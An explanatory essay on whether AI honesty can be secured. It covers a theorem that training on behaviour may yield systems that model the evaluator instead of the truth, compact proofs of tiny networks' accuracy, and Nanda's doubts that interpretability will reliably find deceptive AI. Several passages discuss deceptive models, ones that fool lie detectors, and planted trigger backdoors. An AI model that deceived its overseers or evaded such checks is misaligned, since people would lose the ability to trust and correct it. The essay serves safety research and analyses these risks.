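The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. According to the abstract, no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. That is broader than the theorem, which also assumes that the training method is indifferent between equally successful systems. Real methods may favour some networks, such as simpler ones. A preference for simplicity could favour honesty, since a simulator has to represent the evaluator's opinions as well as the weather, but it could also favour simulation, since the rule "warm means sunny" is much simpler than meteorology. Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so developers could avoid the theorem's conclusion only if they had good reason to think that their method favours honest systems.

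Several further assumptions make the setting simpler than real life:

- Every question asks for the value of one variable, and the system and the developers divide the world into the same variables and use the same names for them.
- The system is never wrong about what it observes.
- The evaluator draws the best possible conclusions from what it can see.

The theorem about honest and truthful answers and the one about an evaluator with predictable mistakes also assume that the system's answer affects only its score. This excludes a forecast that a bank will fail, which could make customers withdraw their money. The main theorem doesn't need that assumption. Relaxing the other assumptions would probably make honesty harder to secure, since it isn't clear what an honest answer is when the question uses a concept the system lacks.

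Feedback based on a model's internals might avoid the problem. If developers could see whether the network was computing if the sun had shone or what the evaluator would think, they could reward the first computation, and training would then distinguish between the two. Friedl and colleagues mention such feedback only as future work. The same problem may recur, however, because whatever reads the internals is also an evaluator. If it is right throughout training but would be wrong elsewhere, training may produce a system that passes the detector without being honest, as experiments on training models against lie detectors have suggested. Developers would therefore need to understand the mechanism well enough to know that their reading of it stays correct in new conditions.

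### Turning understanding into a proof

Developers can also try to prove properties of the finished network, however it was trained. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 tiny language-model-style networks. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are only $64^4$ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so the researchers could run every network on all of them, and found an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent.

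A proof in their sense has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes a network's weights and calculates a number. The other is a mathematical argument that for any network $M$ of this design, the number never exceeds the network's real accuracy:

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M)$$

Running the program on a network therefore gives an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

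Trying every input is one such proof, which requires no understanding but takes the most work. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by studying how the networks do the task. A network gives more attention to larger numbers, multiplying the attention by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

They used this knowledge to reduce the number of cases they had to check. They proved that if a network of this design is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on related inputs with four. For even shorter proofs, they treated parts of the network separately and assumed the worst about whatever they left unexplained. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

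| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also treat parts of the network separately | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the parts | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The last row shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken. When two parts of a network depend on the same input number, the cruder method calculates the worst case for each part separately. It can then use 12 as the number for one part and 50 for the other, even though it can't be both. A better method avoids much of this error and doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

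The proofs also test the explanations they rely on. One explanation simplifies the attention to a single pattern that depends on the size of each number. For networks that it fitted better, proofs of the same length generally gave stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of a network's mechanism, however it was produced, and cites later work with the technique by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Unlike a rating from readers, the guaranteed accuracy doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation seems.

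### From four numbers to a language model

A guarantee of 95.31 per cent accuracy allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers, although the average network makes only about 13,000. The proof involves no sampling, so the guarantee can't be the result of a lucky set of tests. But it is an average over all inputs, so it doesn't exclude a hidden trigger. A network that failed on a single input would still have an accuracy of 99.999994 per cent. To rule out a trigger, the proof would have to show that the network is right on every input that matters.

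Gross and colleagues also found that small unexplained errors quickly ruin a proof. The attention depends on the product of several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately, each simplification was nearly right, but the limit they could prove for the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Similarly, if 100 unknown errors are each +1 or −1, their sum could be as large as 100, but if they are independent it will usually be around 10 or less. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show that the errors partly cancel. In a network with many layers, there may be no short explanation of why they do.

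One proposal is to settle for arguments about what typically happens, which would be weaker than a proof. Such arguments could help against accidental errors, but they may not cover a planted trigger, because whoever plants it deliberately chooses an unusual input.

The networks in the experiment are also far simpler than any chatbot. Each has a single layer and, by my count from its published dimensions, 8,320 weights. DeepSeek-R1 has about 80 million times as many. The experimental networks also have no feed-forward parts, which is where Meng and colleagues located factual recall in GPT-2 XL.

 

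A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network should do. "Output the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has formally defined which answers are true on every topic a user might raise. Song and colleagues note that formal verification gives complete certainty only under stated assumptions, and that methods available in 2025 could not provide strong assurances about how the most capable systems behave.

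Proofs may be more practical for part of a system. One proposal in *The Singapore Consensus* is to extract some of what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code that a computer can verify. The document compares this to a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises her mother the way she does. A chatbot, for example, might pass a tax calculation to verified code. The calculation would then be right for the figures it received, but the network could still misunderstand the user's question and supply the wrong figures.

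### How much can interpretability promise?

Some researchers hope for guarantees, or something close to them, about whole models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that people can currently discover *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) only by trying them. He suggests that developers might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically if they could look inside models. The usual argument for this ambition is that a sophisticated deceptive system could tell its examiners whatever they wanted to hear, but its internal processes would be much harder to fake.

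Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he objects that its supporters recognise the deep flaws in tests of behaviour but assume that interpretability has none. The best tools for reading a network also make errors, and networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so many concepts overlap in the same activations. It is also very hard to prove that a model isn't deceptive, because researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model to be sure.

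His conclusion is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He doubts that current lines of research, in interpretability or anything else, will produce a highly reliable safeguard against it, by which he means roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one of several safeguards, because it may catch problems that other methods miss. He also allows that a breakthrough, perhaps by AI systems doing the research, could change his view.

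One reader replied that if people understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest. This would meet the condition for the comparison with axioms, because no unexamined route to the output would remain. Others answered that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of models they address, and that a supposedly understood part could still carry hidden information in the exact values of its activations. Even if every part made sense on its own, the parts might do something unexpected in combination.

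Nanda's own team has since moved away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards methods that researchers can test on current ones, a change Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness that it was being evaluated, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes, which he considers simple and boring but effective.

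In 2026, researchers are still working towards fuller understanding, but mostly on small models, such as sparse ones whose individual weights they have begun to interpret. Nanda's argument about proving a negative therefore seems right for today's large language models, whose developers can't yet say what most of the mechanism does. It applies less to a small component that people can verify completely, provided the rest of the system can't override its answer.
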